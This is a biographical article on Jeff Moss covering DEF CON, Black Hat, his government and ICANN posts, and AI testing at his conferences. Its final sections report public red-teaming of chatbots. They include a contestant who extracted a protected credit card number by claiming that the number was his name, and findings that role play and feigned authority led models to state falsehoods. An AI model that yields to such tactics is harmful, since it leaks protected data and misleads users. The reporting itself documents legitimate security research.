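# Jeff Moss (The Dark Tangent): founder of DEF CON and Black Hat

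## Who is Jeff Moss, and how did he build DEF CON and Black Hat?

Jeff Moss is an American computer-security specialist who founded two conferences that meet in Las Vegas each summer: DEF CON, a convention for hackers, in 1993, and Black Hat, a professional security conference, in 1997. People who follow AI security come across him because researchers now use both events to attack AI systems and report the flaws they find. He has also advised governments and served as chief security officer of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses.

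At these events, a hacker is someone who studies how a system works in order to make it do what its makers did not intend. The word does not imply crime, though many people assume it does. In an interview for eWeek's *Black Hat, DEF CON Founder Offers Insight Into Security Shows, Trends* (2015), Moss said that he spent no time with computer criminals and a great deal with "old-school hackers". Hackers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a system break its own security rules. Disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw, and later the public, so that the maker fixes it. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its failures before an adversary does.

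Moss's handle, or hacker pseudonym, is The Dark Tangent. He told VentureBeat in 2008 that he took it from *D'Arc Tangent*, a comic book that ran for only one issue and was about an intelligent robot that acquires a personality.

### From a bulletin board to a hotel in Las Vegas

Moss got his first computer at ten. He liked that he could hold an adult conversation with people all over the country while still too young to drive or vote. They talked on bulletin board systems, computers that users dialled into over a phone line to read messages and swap files. Many boards passed messages to each other through networks, the most popular of which was FidoNet.

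Through high school and college, Moss ran a board called A Dark Tangent System. He explained on the podcast Malicious Life that relaying messages required expensive long-distance calls, which he could afford because he worked temporary jobs. Other operators could therefore rely on his board as a place to drop off and pick up bundles of messages. It became a North American hub for eleven or twelve networks, some devoted to hacking, some to pirated software and some to phone phreaking, the manipulation of the telephone system.

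One of these networks, PlatinumNet, belonged to a Canadian who had to close it because his father had taken a new job. He and Moss agreed to throw a farewell party in the United States, where most of the users lived, but the Canadian then dropped out of contact for good. According to the convention's own first-person history, preserved on CosmoLearning's *DEFCON* page, this left Moss planning a party for a network that had shut down except for his American nodes. He decided to invite the members of all his other networks, and then everyone on the internet chat channel #hack. Around the same time, the $2,000 hard disk that held his bulletin board failed, as did his tape backups. He lost most of six years' work and moved his promotion of the party to the internet sooner than he otherwise would have.

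Moss planned DEF CON with two other hacker gatherings in mind. SummerCon was invitation-only and he had not been invited, so he decided to open his to anyone. HoHoCon met in a Texas city that closed at five o'clock, and he remembers guests setting fire to garbage cans in the hotel by 5:30. He chose Las Vegas, which stayed open all night, though he had never been there. He figured that if the conference failed, he would lose one or two thousand dollars.

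The name DEF CON had several sources. Moss wanted to avoid tying it to a season or a holiday, as other conventions had done. The letters DEF are on the 3 key of a telephone, and DEFCON is American military shorthand for "defense condition". Moss also drew on the film *WarGames*, whose young hero lives in Seattle, as Moss did, and chooses Las Vegas as a target for nuclear attack.

The first DEF CON almost certainly took place in July 1993, although many accounts say June and InfoconDB's *DEF CON 1 (1993)* entry, which lists admission at $30, gives 9 to 11 June. *DoubleSpace may not scan your hardware, but DEF CON denizens do* (Cringely, 1993), an InfoWorld column of 19 July, describes the event as having happened the week before, and InfoconDB's *Introduction* entry dates Moss's opening talk to 10 July. Moss described a crowd that gathered on a Friday and heard the talks on the Saturday, which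 fits 9 to 11 July but not 9 to 11 June, which began on a Wednesday.

Moss wrote in his review, *DEF CON I, Las Vegas 1993*, that he had planned for at most 100 people and got about 110, in one conference room at the Sands Hotel. Cringely put the median age of the hackers at 17. Within hours, some of them had opened a telephone junction box to look for an outside line, and the hotel threatened to throw everyone out. That night a group drove to the local AT&T office, raided its dumpster, and came back with catalogues, a few network phone numbers and a lot of fast-food packaging. By Sunday somebody had the password to the hotel's computer and offered to use it if the management gave Moss any more trouble.

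The talks were more serious than the setting. Dan Farmer, who worked on security at Sun Microsystems, explained how intruders take full control of Unix machines. Mark Ludwig, who had written a book on computer viruses, described a virus that would offer to encrypt an infected computer's disk with a password the owner chose. Moss has said that he wanted to hear from people who did these things for a living because, before search engines, stories about raids and break-ins spread by word of mouth and were embellished with each telling.

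The speakers included Gail Thackeray, an Arizona prosecutor known for her part in Operation Sundevil, a federal campaign against hackers and software pirates. She told the room, "I'm not here to bust you", and asked only that nobody commit a felony in front of her. By midnight on Friday, a crowd had gathered around her, asking careful hypothetical questions about encrypted disks.

The customs of that weekend have lasted. People came under their handles, and Moss's review mentions Dead Addict, Red Five and Code Ripper. The Verge's *Def con xx twenty years of hacker evolution* recounts that they paid cash, and badges still don't generally carry names. An organiser who takes cash and records no names has no attendance list for anyone to demand. That was a practical concern in 1993. One man on the programme stayed away because federal agencies had helped kick in his door, and another told the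 audience that the authorities had seized his equipment and never charged him or returned it.

Moss assumed that federal agents would come whether or not he invited them, so he faxed them an invitation. When he phoned to follow up, there was a long pause before the person on the line said, "We are aware of your activities." In 2008 Moss attributed that line to the Secret Service, but he later attributed it to an FBI agent in Las Vegas on the podcast Malicious Life. The FBI agent was friendly but declined because his office handled enforcement and could not speak about policy. On the last day, as the organisers were clearing the room, a stranger lifted his shirt to show Moss an FBI badge.

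This led to a game called Spot the Fed. Anyone who thought they had found a government agent pointed the person out, the suspect could respond, and the bystanders voted. If they agreed, the accuser won a T-shirt that said so, and the agent got one too. The first suspect, a man in a suit who talked like a policeman, turned out to be a writer scouting for a publisher. Moss is convinced that the early friendliness set the tone for everything afterwards. Nobody can test that, but agents did eventually give talks. *A Defcon IV trip synopsis* (Reid, 1997) lists FBI agents on the programme, talking about their new computer crime division. Still, in 2001 the FBI arrested a speaker, the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov, in his hotel room after the convention.

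### Black Hat and the professionals

Moss never meant to make a career of conferences, and he ran DEF CON on the side while working in computer security. He studied criminal justice at Gonzaga University in Spokane and then worked in the information-security division of Ernst & Young, the accounting firm. Later, as a director at Secure Computing Corporation, he helped set up its professional services department in the United States, Asia and Australia. He describes himself in those years as a penetration tester before the job had that name, paid by clients to break into their systems.

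Black Hat grew out of DEF CON in 1997 and served the people Moss met in his day job. LinuxSecurity's *Hacking Vegas at Black Hat and DEF CON* describes it as an event held before DEF CON, friendlier to corporate and "button-down" security staff and partly funded by corporate sponsors. CMP Media (2005), which later bought Black Hat, said Moss aimed to bring the best of the computer underground together with leading security professionals from large companies and federal agencies. In 2015 Moss said he had wanted "a professional venue".

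Moss told VentureBeat in 2008 that "Black Hat is like college and Defcon is the fraternity party," though he added that the party had good talks too. The two events are priced accordingly. Michels (2010) reported in *Black Hat and Defcon Founder Jeff Moss* that a Black Hat ticket cost up to $5,000 and a DEF CON ticket $140, cash only. Two years later DEF CON charged $200, still in cash and with no pre-registration, according to Black Hat's *DEF CON registration* notes. Black Hat delegates could collect their DEF CON badges at the Black Hat hotel. By 2026 DEF CON cost $520 at the door. It now sells tickets online as well, but attendees can still queue to pay in cash.

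Few teenagers can pay $5,000, so Black Hat and DEF CON draw different audiences. Black Hat (2014) reported that more than half of the people at its 2014 Las Vegas conference came from companies with over 1,000 employees, 55 per cent were managers or above, and about 61 per cent had a say in what their company bought. These figures come from a sales department, but they describe a trade conference accurately enough. DEF CON had addressed a different public from the start. The invitation to its second meeting called for the "underground" of computer culture, including hackers, phreaks, virus writers, civil-liberties groups, futurists and artists (DEF CON, 1994).

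The two events also chose their talks differently. Moss said in 2008 that he picked DEF CON talks he wanted to see himself, such as how to hack an Xbox or a satellite system, how to pick a lock, and the odd conspiracy theory. Those topics didn't make sense at Black Hat, which had a corporate focus. By 2015, Black Hat had a review board of more than twenty experts, who received almost 600 submissions that year, up from the usual few hundred.

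Both conferences face the problem of disclosure. Moss favours what he calls responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the party concerned, gives it time to produce a fix, and then makes the flaw public. He also holds that companies cannot judge their risks if they can read only press announcements and product literature. Vendors and public bodies have sometimes disagreed. In 2008 Boston's transit authority sued to stop three students from presenting flaws in its ticketing system at DEF CON. Moss allowed that pulling a talk might sometimes be right, but thought most such cases were overreactions by vendors who did not understand the research.

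Black Hat had faced a worse case three years earlier. In the summer of 2005, Michael Lynn, a researcher at the firm Internet Security Systems, quit his job to show a Black Hat audience that an attacker could run hostile code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct traffic across the internet. Cisco and Internet Security Systems sued both Lynn and Black Hat. The parties settled that November, and Moss sold the conference within weeks.

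### The sale to CMP Media

CMP Media, a publisher and trade-show company in New York State, announced its purchase of Black Hat on 15 November 2005 without giving a price. Naraine's *CMP Media Buys Black Hat* (2005) put the price in the range of $14 million, while The Register's *CMP Media dons Black Hat* (2005) and SC Media's *Black Hat worth $10M to CMP* both put it at about $10 million. Later accounts, including the 2015 eWeek interview, repeat a "reported" $13.9 million. The closest to an official figure is £27.3 million for Black Hat and three other businesses combined, given in *Pre-close Season Update* (2005), a stock-exchange filing by CMP's British parent, United Business Media. Either press figure fits within that total, so $13.9 million is best read as a good estimate.

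The sale covered Black Hat's consulting, training and conference businesses, but not DEF CON, which was a separate company. Moss told Naraine that CMP had shown no interest in DEF CON and that he would never have sold it anyway. He stayed on as Director of Black Hat, building the programme and working with speakers, which he called the part he loved most. CMP would supply the means for Black Hat to expand abroad. By 2015 he had stepped back to consulting for the conference and was glad to be free of the daily strain.

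Some in the field feared the new owner would avoid controversy, and The Register reported worries that CMP might "crush the life" out of the event. Jennifer Granick (2005), the lawyer who had negotiated Lynn's settlement with Cisco, wrote in *Dark Cloud Hovers Over Black Hat* that people were wondering whether a larger and richer owner would shield the conference from lawsuits or give in more easily to companies that wanted flaws kept quiet. She was more worried that anyone who published security information had to fear the courts at all. Moss replied that the talks with CMP had begun before the Cisco affair and continued through it, and that publishers were used to this sort of thing. Black Hat did not shrink, and it held 113 briefings in 2014, but that number doesn't show which talks a cautious owner might have turned away.

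In 2018 Informa, another British events company, took over United Business Media's business, and Black Hat has belonged to it since.

### DEF CON outgrows its founder

Moss kept DEF CON, and it continued to grow. He estimates that about 300 people came to the second one. The third drew enough people who were merely curious to make him doubt the whole idea, with guests stealing microphones and breaking into the hotel's bars to pour their own drinks. In one particularly destructive early year, people rewired the hotel's lift buttons so that no one knew which floor they would reach, and someone tore out a corridor's worth of half-installed smoke detectors, for which Moss was never billed. Staff at one hotel told Moss, when he asked, that his crowd was not as bad as the American Heart Association.

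The change that affected him more was that he could no longer keep track of everything at DEF CON. By the fifth convention at the latest, too much was happening in too many rooms, and he was hearing the best stories second-hand. He saw that he would have to accept this or cap attendance, and he chose to accept it. More than 8,500 people came in 2008, and an estimated 30,000 in 2019.

Much of DEF CON now takes place in villages, volunteer-run sections that each focus on one subject, such as voting machines, cars or AI. Many have their own talks and contests. DEF CON has also expanded abroad, with a trial edition, DEF CON China Beta, in Beijing in May 2018, co-hosted by the Chinese technology company Baidu, and a full edition there in 2019. The pandemic ended plans for another. DEF CON Singapore opened in April 2026.

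DEF CON's growth also led to formal rules. As late as 2008, Moss said that he set an example and hoped people would follow it. In February 2022 the organisers permanently banned Christopher Hadnagy, citing reports that he had violated the code of conduct. Hadnagy had for years run DEF CON's contests in social engineering (getting past security by deceiving people). He denied wrongdoing and sued for defamation, but in 2025 a judge dismissed the suit for good, ruling that he could not prove the statements about him were false.

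The organisers made that decision themselves, and DEF CON is still a private company with Moss as its president. The year before the thirtieth DEF CON, he said on the podcast Malicious Life that he wanted the conference to outlast him and was wondering whether it should become a foundation.

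## What did he do for governments and ICANN, and why do some hackers object?

In 2009, sixteen years after Moss faxed federal agents an invitation to the first DEF CON, the US Department of Homeland Security asked him for advice. Since then he has sat on several official bodies in the United States and Britain, and he was an executive at ICANN for nearly three years. His government posts were advisory, so what he achieved in them depended on what officials did with his advice. Some hackers object to how close he has brought DEF CON to the state.

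### The Homeland Security Advisory Council

The council, known as HSAC, gives the Secretary of Homeland Security non-binding advice. Moss joined in June 2009 as one of sixteen members, according to Softpedia's *ICANN Appoints Renowned Hacker as Chief Security Officer*. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *About HSAC* page lists William Webster, a judge who had run both the FBI and the CIA, as chair and William Bratton, a police chief, as vice chair. Much of the council's work had little to do with computers, such as its task forces on the south-western border and on how communities recover from disasters.

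Moss's main contribution concerned staffing. On 6 June 2012, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano announced a Task Force on CyberSkills, co-chaired by Moss and Alan Paller, founder of the SANS Institute, a security training company. She asked how the department could help the country train cybersecurity specialists, and how it could hire and keep them itself. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *CyberSkills Task Force Report* (2012) attributed part of the shortage to the department's own practices. The department had given contractors many of the hands-on jobs that candidates most wanted, such as penetration testing, and so had fewer to offer its own recruits. It had also described the skills it needed too loosely to distinguish people who could do the work from people who only knew about it.

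The task force's eleven recommendations included that the department keep a list of its essential tasks and regularly test its staff on them in realistic scenarios, much as pilots must requalify. It should also build a team of about 600 federal employees with those skills. To find them, it should start a two-year programme in community colleges, raise the standards for universities it recognised as cybersecurity schools, and train more veterans. A "CyberReserve" of former staff and outside experts would stand by for emergencies. The members thought penetration testing was the best place to start, because someone who knows how to break into a system is also better at monitoring and designing one. The figure of 600 was a rough estimate based on comparisons with other large organisations, made before the department had finished counting its existing specialists.

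Federal News Network reported that Napolitano endorsed the recommendations at once and said the department would begin to carry them out. They did not end the shortage. Ten years later, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, which Moss had by then joined, cited the 2012 report in its *Report to the CISA Director* as an example of how often people had addressed the federal "cyber workforce crisis". The committee wrote that recruiting and keeping skilled people would be an "ongoing challenge". The shortage might have been worse without the task force, but nobody has shown that it would have been.

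### Chief security officer of ICANN

ICANN hired Moss as its security officer in April 2011. It coordinates the top level of the domain name system, the directory that translates names people can remember, such as example.org, into the numerical addresses computers use to find each other. This top level, called the root zone, lists who runs each ending, such as .com or .org, and the operator of each ending keeps the list of names below it. ICANN also decides which new endings to add. Its security officer can protect ICANN's own computers, help keep the root accurate and available, and warn the other operators of threats. He cannot secure a company's website, stop a thief who has stolen the password to someone's domain account, or remove malicious software from anyone's laptop.

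Some people who welcomed the appointment expected much more. In ICANN's news release, its chief executive, Rod Beckstrom, said he could think of nobody who understood "the security threats facing Internet users" better than Moss, a line the Associated Press (2011) repeated. A member of the House of Lords spoke of winning a "digital cold war". The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study how the internet is run, replied that ICANN fights no such war and "just adds new TLDs to the root zone". TLDs are top-level domains, the endings of internet addresses. ICANN already had a committee of security experts and had introduced digital signatures at the root, which let a computer check that an answer is genuine. The group therefore asked what Moss's job was, and added that he would be welcome if he was a practical person who understood ICANN's limits.

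When Moss left ICANN, it singled out his work on name collisions. ICANN was about to add many new domain endings, and some of them matched names that companies already used on their private networks. If a firm had called its internal mail server "mail.corp" and somebody then opened a public .corp, the firm's computers might send their traffic to a stranger. Moss and his colleague John Crain helped ICANN devise ways to study these collisions and deal with them. In ICANN (2013), the notice of his departure, Moss said he was confident that name collisions would raise no major issues "that can't be responded to responsibly", because the new endings would arrive gradually. He left at the end of that year. Crain succeeded him with a new title and a brief limited to the internet's "unique identifier systems", which is close to the narrow job that the academics had described in 2011.

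Moss was also a non-resident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, for about ten years, in its programme on cybersecurity and foreign policy. In 2017 he became a commissioner of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group that proposed non-binding rules for how states should behave online.

### CISA's advisory committee

His most substantial advisory work was for CISA, the agency within Homeland Security that helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. In December 2021, Moss was named one of the first 23 members of its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (CSAC). Congress provided for the committee in a defence act, and it advises CISA's director, who may reject its recommendations. At their first meeting, the members received a classified threat briefing, according to CISA (2021).

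Moss chaired a subcommittee that began as "Igniting the Hacker Community". By March 2022 it had become the Technical Advisory Council, which Moss said was meant for a broader community than hackers (CISA, *CSAC Quarterly Meeting Summary*, 2022). CISA wanted "direct feedback from front-line practitioners" (CISA, *CSAC Subcommittee Fact Sheet*, 2022). The members included independent researchers, a Microsoft security executive and Kurt Opsahl, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

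The council first addressed the disclosure of security flaws, which had brought Moss a lawsuit at Black Hat in 2005. When someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer may be hostile or may no longer exist. Publishing the flaw alerts attackers as well as users, but keeping quiet leaves users unaware of the risk. In the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Vulnerability Discovery and Disclosure Recommendations* (2022), the council asked CISA to work with Congress and the Justice Department to reduce the legal liability of people who report flaws in good faith. It cited as a model the security-research exemptions to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which otherwise forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.

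The council's other proposals were meant to save finders time and reward them. It wanted CISA to offer cash awards and public recognition, run a single platform for reports that concern several agencies, and let finders see what had happened to their reports. It also wanted every federal civilian agency to be required to publish a standard file, security.txt, with instructions for reporting a flaw. Manufacturers would hand over a copy of every version of the software built into their devices, so that researchers could one day analyse it automatically.

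CISA had no power to change the law on liability. In May 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That was a month before the council reported, so the council can't take credit for it. It is unclear how far CISA pursued the liability question afterwards.

CISA's responses to the council's later work are easier to trace. OODA Loop's *Updates and Recommendations from the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee* describes advice Moss presented in September 2023 on helping communities that sophisticated attackers have repeatedly targeted and that can do little to defend themselves. That month the full committee approved 108 recommendations on all its subjects, and CISA (2024) said it had accepted nearly all of them, at least in part.

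That December the council made 27 recommendations on memory safety, which mostly means writing software in languages, such as Rust, that rule out a common class of errors in how programs use memory. In *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on December 5, 2023*, CISA's director, Jen Easterly (2024), accepted 20 and refused seven. She agreed to ask chip makers for hardware that catches such errors and to support a public list of important software written in safer languages. She refused to seek government money for the foundations behind those languages or to set up a memory-safety council. She also refused to recommend "legal safe harbors", which would have protected companies that followed good security practice, not hackers who reported flaws. Easterly explained that CISA turned down recommendations it could not act on, for instance because it lacked the resources or the authority.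 Of the 20 she accepted, she marked two as complete, gave ten a target date and left eight without one.

For 2024 Easterly asked the council about open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Its developers, often volunteers, accept no liability for it, while governments increasingly hold software suppliers responsible for security. In the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Open Source Security* (2024), the council proposed a curator, an organisation that takes the free code, keeps it patched and accepts responsibility for it to users. Red Hat does this commercially with the Linux operating system, and the council suggested that one federal agency might do it for the others and for state and local governments. The council also found that fixing bugs had become harder than finding them, because automated tools could find hundreds at a time and overwhelm the volunteers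 who had to fix them.

The assignment also covered AI. *2024 Annual Report* (Green and DeWalt, 2024) records that CISA had asked how to limit the misuse of powerful models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are widely available. When Moss presented the council's recommendations on 11 October 2024, the one on AI was that CISA should encourage open-source models that come with information about the model and its training data, so that outsiders can audit and reproduce them. The committee approved it, along with a request for a guide to using open-source software safely and contributing fixes back. In August 2026 CISA published a guide for federal agencies that covers safe use, contributing fixes and evaluating open-source AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). The guide closely matches the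 council's advice, but this does not prove that the advice led to it.

By then Moss had lost his seat. CISA's *October 11, 2024 Meeting Summary* (2025) confirms that he was still a member at that meeting. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, immediately ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). In a protest letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), Senator Gary Peters listed CSAC among the department's active committees. Neither man named Moss, but Huffman's order covered him unless he had resigned since the October meeting. ITWeb's *Jeff Moss*, a speaker biography from 2025, puts his membership in the past tense.

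Huffman cited the "misuse of resources" and told the dismissed members that they could reapply. TechTarget reported that an unnamed senior official accused advisory committees of pushing agendas that undermined national security. Huffman could dismiss CSAC's members but could not abolish the committee, because Congress had created it by law.

The ITWeb biography lists two more posts. Moss was a special government employee, a status for temporary or part-time advisers, at the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. In 2025 he was a member of the UK Government Cyber Advisory Board, through which outside experts advise the British government.

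### The quarrel over DEF CON's state ties

Hackers had argued about these ties for years. Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), gave a keynote at DEF CON in 2012. The next summer, after Edward Snowden had revealed how widely the agency collected people's communications, Moss publicly asked federal agents to stay away from the convention. The break did not last, and Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, spoke at DEF CON in both 2024 and 2025.

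In August 2025, the journalist Jack Poulson argued in *When counterculture and empire merge* that DEF CON had aligned itself with the American military and was alienating many hackers. Much of his evidence comes from that month's convention. At a party on the opening Friday, an association of military cyber professionals handed out flyers urging "Loyalty to the United States", while a screen showed the logos of two defence contractors, CACI and Peraton. In November 2024, a federal court had ordered CACI to pay $42 million in damages over the torture of Iraqi civilians at Abu Ghraib prison. Anduril, which makes armed drones, sponsored a maritime hacking village where many events dealt with a possible conflict over Taiwan. The US Army ran a contest for AI tools that combine battlefield data. Poulson also pointed to the military's research contests at DEF CON and to Moss's induction into the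 "Order of Thor" in 2023 for services to the military's cyber community.

He also objected to the plans for conventions in Bahrain and Singapore. He called both countries authoritarian and noted their military links with the United States, whose Fifth Fleet is based in Bahrain.

The argument became public when Moss interviewed Nakasone on stage that Friday. According to Wired's *Ex-NSA Chief Paul Nakasone Has a Warning for the Tech World*, Moss began by saying that "technology has become political and basically every one of us is conflicted". Nakasone talked mostly about America's rivals and about ransomware, malicious software that locks up victims' data for payment. He said the country was making no progress on ransomware, and worried that officials in Washington were much older than the people building technology. At the end, Poulson writes, Moss took a jello shot beside Nakasone and shouted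 "Go Army". Jeremy Hammond, who had gone to prison for the 2011 hack of the intelligence contractor Stratfor, then called Nakasone a "war criminal", shouted "Free Palestine", and was forcibly removed from the conference.

Poulson does not establish who gave the order. At the closing session, the organisers mentioned two "left wing" removals and said that both people had earned them. That label will not reassure anyone who suspects a political motive, but Poulson's account also contains evidence against one. The day after Hammond's removal, the security researcher Micah Lee told a DEF CON audience that an American air strike in Yemen had been a war crime and that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. He got loud applause, and Poulson reports no attempt to stop him. The difference may simply be that Hammond had interrupted someone else's session, while Lee was giving his own talk. Even so,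 the removal confirmed what some hackers already thought. The transparency activist Lorax Horne wrote, "Real hackers get kicked out of DEF CON."

Moss had made his case for working with governments shortly before, so he was not replying to Poulson. Poulson quotes him as saying, in an interview with Recorded Future News, which belongs to a threat-intelligence company, that if hackers have no seat at the table, "the decision might be made against you". The outlet's *Jeff Moss on DEF CON and its shadow power* (Temple-Raston and Powers, 2025), published that week, introduced DEF CON as a place where the US government "quietly recruits from the back of the room", a description Moss's critics would not dispute.

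Moss's experience in these posts supports a fair part of his case. Through the technical council, independent researchers and a civil-liberties lawyer could tell CISA's director what hackers needed, including less legal risk when they report a flaw. She accepted most of the council's advice on memory safety, but she could not supply money or legal powers that CISA lacked. Hackers' access also depended on officials' willingness to hear them, and a new administration took away the council seats in a day.

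Poulson says little about any of this. He mentions the 2009 appointment only in passing, as a sign of closeness, and does not show that Moss's advice served the military. His best support is the CyberSkills task force, which was meant to bring more skilled hackers into government, but those hackers would have defended civilian networks. His criticism of the convention is stronger, because contractors pay for parties and sponsor villages there. Moss's argument about having a seat at the table does not justify that. Hackers can advise CISA on disclosure without CACI sponsoring their party, and a convention in Bahrain gives them no influence in Washington.

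## How did his conferences become a testing ground for AI?

Other people organised most of the AI testing at Moss's conferences. Volunteers ran the villages. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the largest contests, and the White House backed one of them. Moss provided the convention and a crowd that likes finding ways to break things. This division of work began in 2017 with tests of voting machines.

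### Voting machines

The Voting Machine Hacking Village opened at DEF CON in July 2017. Its organisers included the computer scientist Matt Blaze, the election-security researcher Harri Hursti and Jake Braun, who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security. They collected more than 25 voting machines and electronic poll books, many of them second-hand, and let anyone take them apart. A recent exemption to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act had made such research legal. By the end of the weekend, visitors had breached every piece of equipment in some way. A researcher from Denmark took control of a WINVote machine over Wi-Fi within minutes, using a flaw known since 2003. One poll book still held the records of more than 650,000 voters in Shelby County, Tennessee.

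Moss and five co-authors wrote up the findings that autumn and presented their report at the Atlantic Council, where he was a fellow. After DEF CON, Virginia's election officials had asked the state's technology agency to examine the paperless touchscreen machines that some counties and cities still used. The State Board of Elections banned them in September, before the presentation and two months before an election for governor. The village hastened this decision, but a state law already required Virginia to give up the machines by 2020. Virginia had stopped using the WINVote, the machine in the weekend's most famous break-in, in 2015.

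Election officials elsewhere were less impressed. In 2018 the National Association of Secretaries of State objected that the village gave people unlimited physical access, which nobody gets at a polling station, to machines that were mostly no longer in use. Some manufacturers came to accept the village anyway. In *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, DEF CON Franklin's report for policymakers on the 2024 convention, Blaze and Catherine Terranova describe a vendor that brought its proposed mobile voting system to the village, where visitors found critical flaws in it that weekend.

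The AI contests copied this approach. Outsiders test the real system and report what breaks, and the organisers pass the findings to policymakers. But while hackers can buy a voting machine second-hand, most leading chatbots run on their makers' servers. The organisers of an AI contest therefore usually need the companies' consent, which gives the companies a say in the test.

### Programs that find and repair flaws

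In August 2016, a year before the Voting Village opened, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge at one of DEF CON's hotels. Seven computer systems competed against each other with no human help. Each received programs it had never seen, without the source code, and had to find the flaws in them, repair its own copies without stopping them from working, and prove that it could exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. The organisers of DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament, in which teams of hackers attack one another's systems for points, then let Mayhem play against humans, and it came last.

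Unlike those systems, the entries in DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), used large language models. DARPA announced the contest at Black Hat in August 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and each team built a system to find and patch them automatically. *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024) put the total payout at over $29 million and reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the teams access to their models.

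At the semifinal, held at DEF CON in 2024, the systems found 22 of the planted flaws and fixed 15. In the widely used database SQLite, a team from Georgia Tech also found a flaw that nobody had planted and that years of audits had missed. SQLite's developers fixed it in about a week. Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final.

DARPA announced the results of the final at DEF CON in August 2025. The systems had found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The 54 were 77 per cent of the total, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal. Each task cost an average of about $152. Team Atlanta, made up of Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, came second and third. The systems also found 18 previously unknown flaws in the same software. These are better evidence that the method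 works outside a contest, because planted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones.

### Two thousand people against eight chatbots

The AI Village invited the public to test AI models in August 2023, the same week DARPA announced AIxCC, in which the models did the testing. Sven Cattell had founded the village in 2018. For this contest, the Generative Red Team Challenge, it worked with two non-profits, Rumman Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence and Austin Carson's SeedAI. In the village's announcement, Cattell argued that companies had mostly done such testing in private, and that the models' varied problems would persist until more people knew how to look for them.

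Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight organisations that supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. The White House had announced in May that leading developers would take part. Its science office sponsored the contest. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Mislove, an official there, described it as the first public event of its kind. The convention's listing for a talk by Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury, *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, mentions observers from the White House, two federal science agencies and the European Union. Moss hosted the contest but was not one of its organisers.

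About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* describes a room with 156 laptops, where each contestant had 50 minutes and chose tasks from a board like the one on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Getting a model to tell a falsehood about a political figure earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group of people earned 50. Contestants typed ordinary sentences, so they needed no programming skills. Ben Bowman, a student who had never used AI before, had to extract a credit card number the chatbot was supposed to keep secret. He told it that his name was the card number on file, then asked it for his name. The reporter got one chatbot to write a news article about the Great Depression of 1992, but could not get any chatbot to defame Taylor Swift.

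The organisers set 21 tasks, which ranged from making a model get arithmetic wrong to making it excuse human rights abuses. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. The credit card task was the most popular. Contestants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702, or about 42 per cent (the slides give 45). That figure does not measure how often the models fail, because contestants submitted only the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded.

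Victor Storchan, Chowdhury, Cattell and two colleagues published their analysis the following year. The main result, reported in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, was that contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. According to the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the best tactics looked much like normal use. Asking for a story or a role play worked, and so did sounding like an authority on a subject, because the model would then agree with a false claim. An ordinary user who mentions an opinion or some personal details may therefore get a wrong answer without trying to trick the model. When people wrote aggressively, the models mostly matched their tone and in a few cases calmed things down,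 rather than pushing them to greater extremes as social media algorithms can.

These findings describe chatbots in general and cannot be used to rank the companies. The published conversations did not identify the vendor, and the models were not comparable because some were research versions with little safety training, while others had additional filters. The authors included people from Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest, though they stated that they had worked independently.

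### Bounties for flaws in OLMo

The 2023 contest rewarded single examples of bad behaviour. Its organisers knew this was a weakness, because a language model's output is partly random and a developer can dismiss one bad answer as a fluke. So for 2024, AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* asked contestants for sets of examples large enough to show a tendency. The target was OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, paired with a filter called WildGuard. Contestants received a model card, a document stating what the system was meant to do, and had to show that the system did something else. A panel from the developer's side judged each report, and independent experts were available for disputes.

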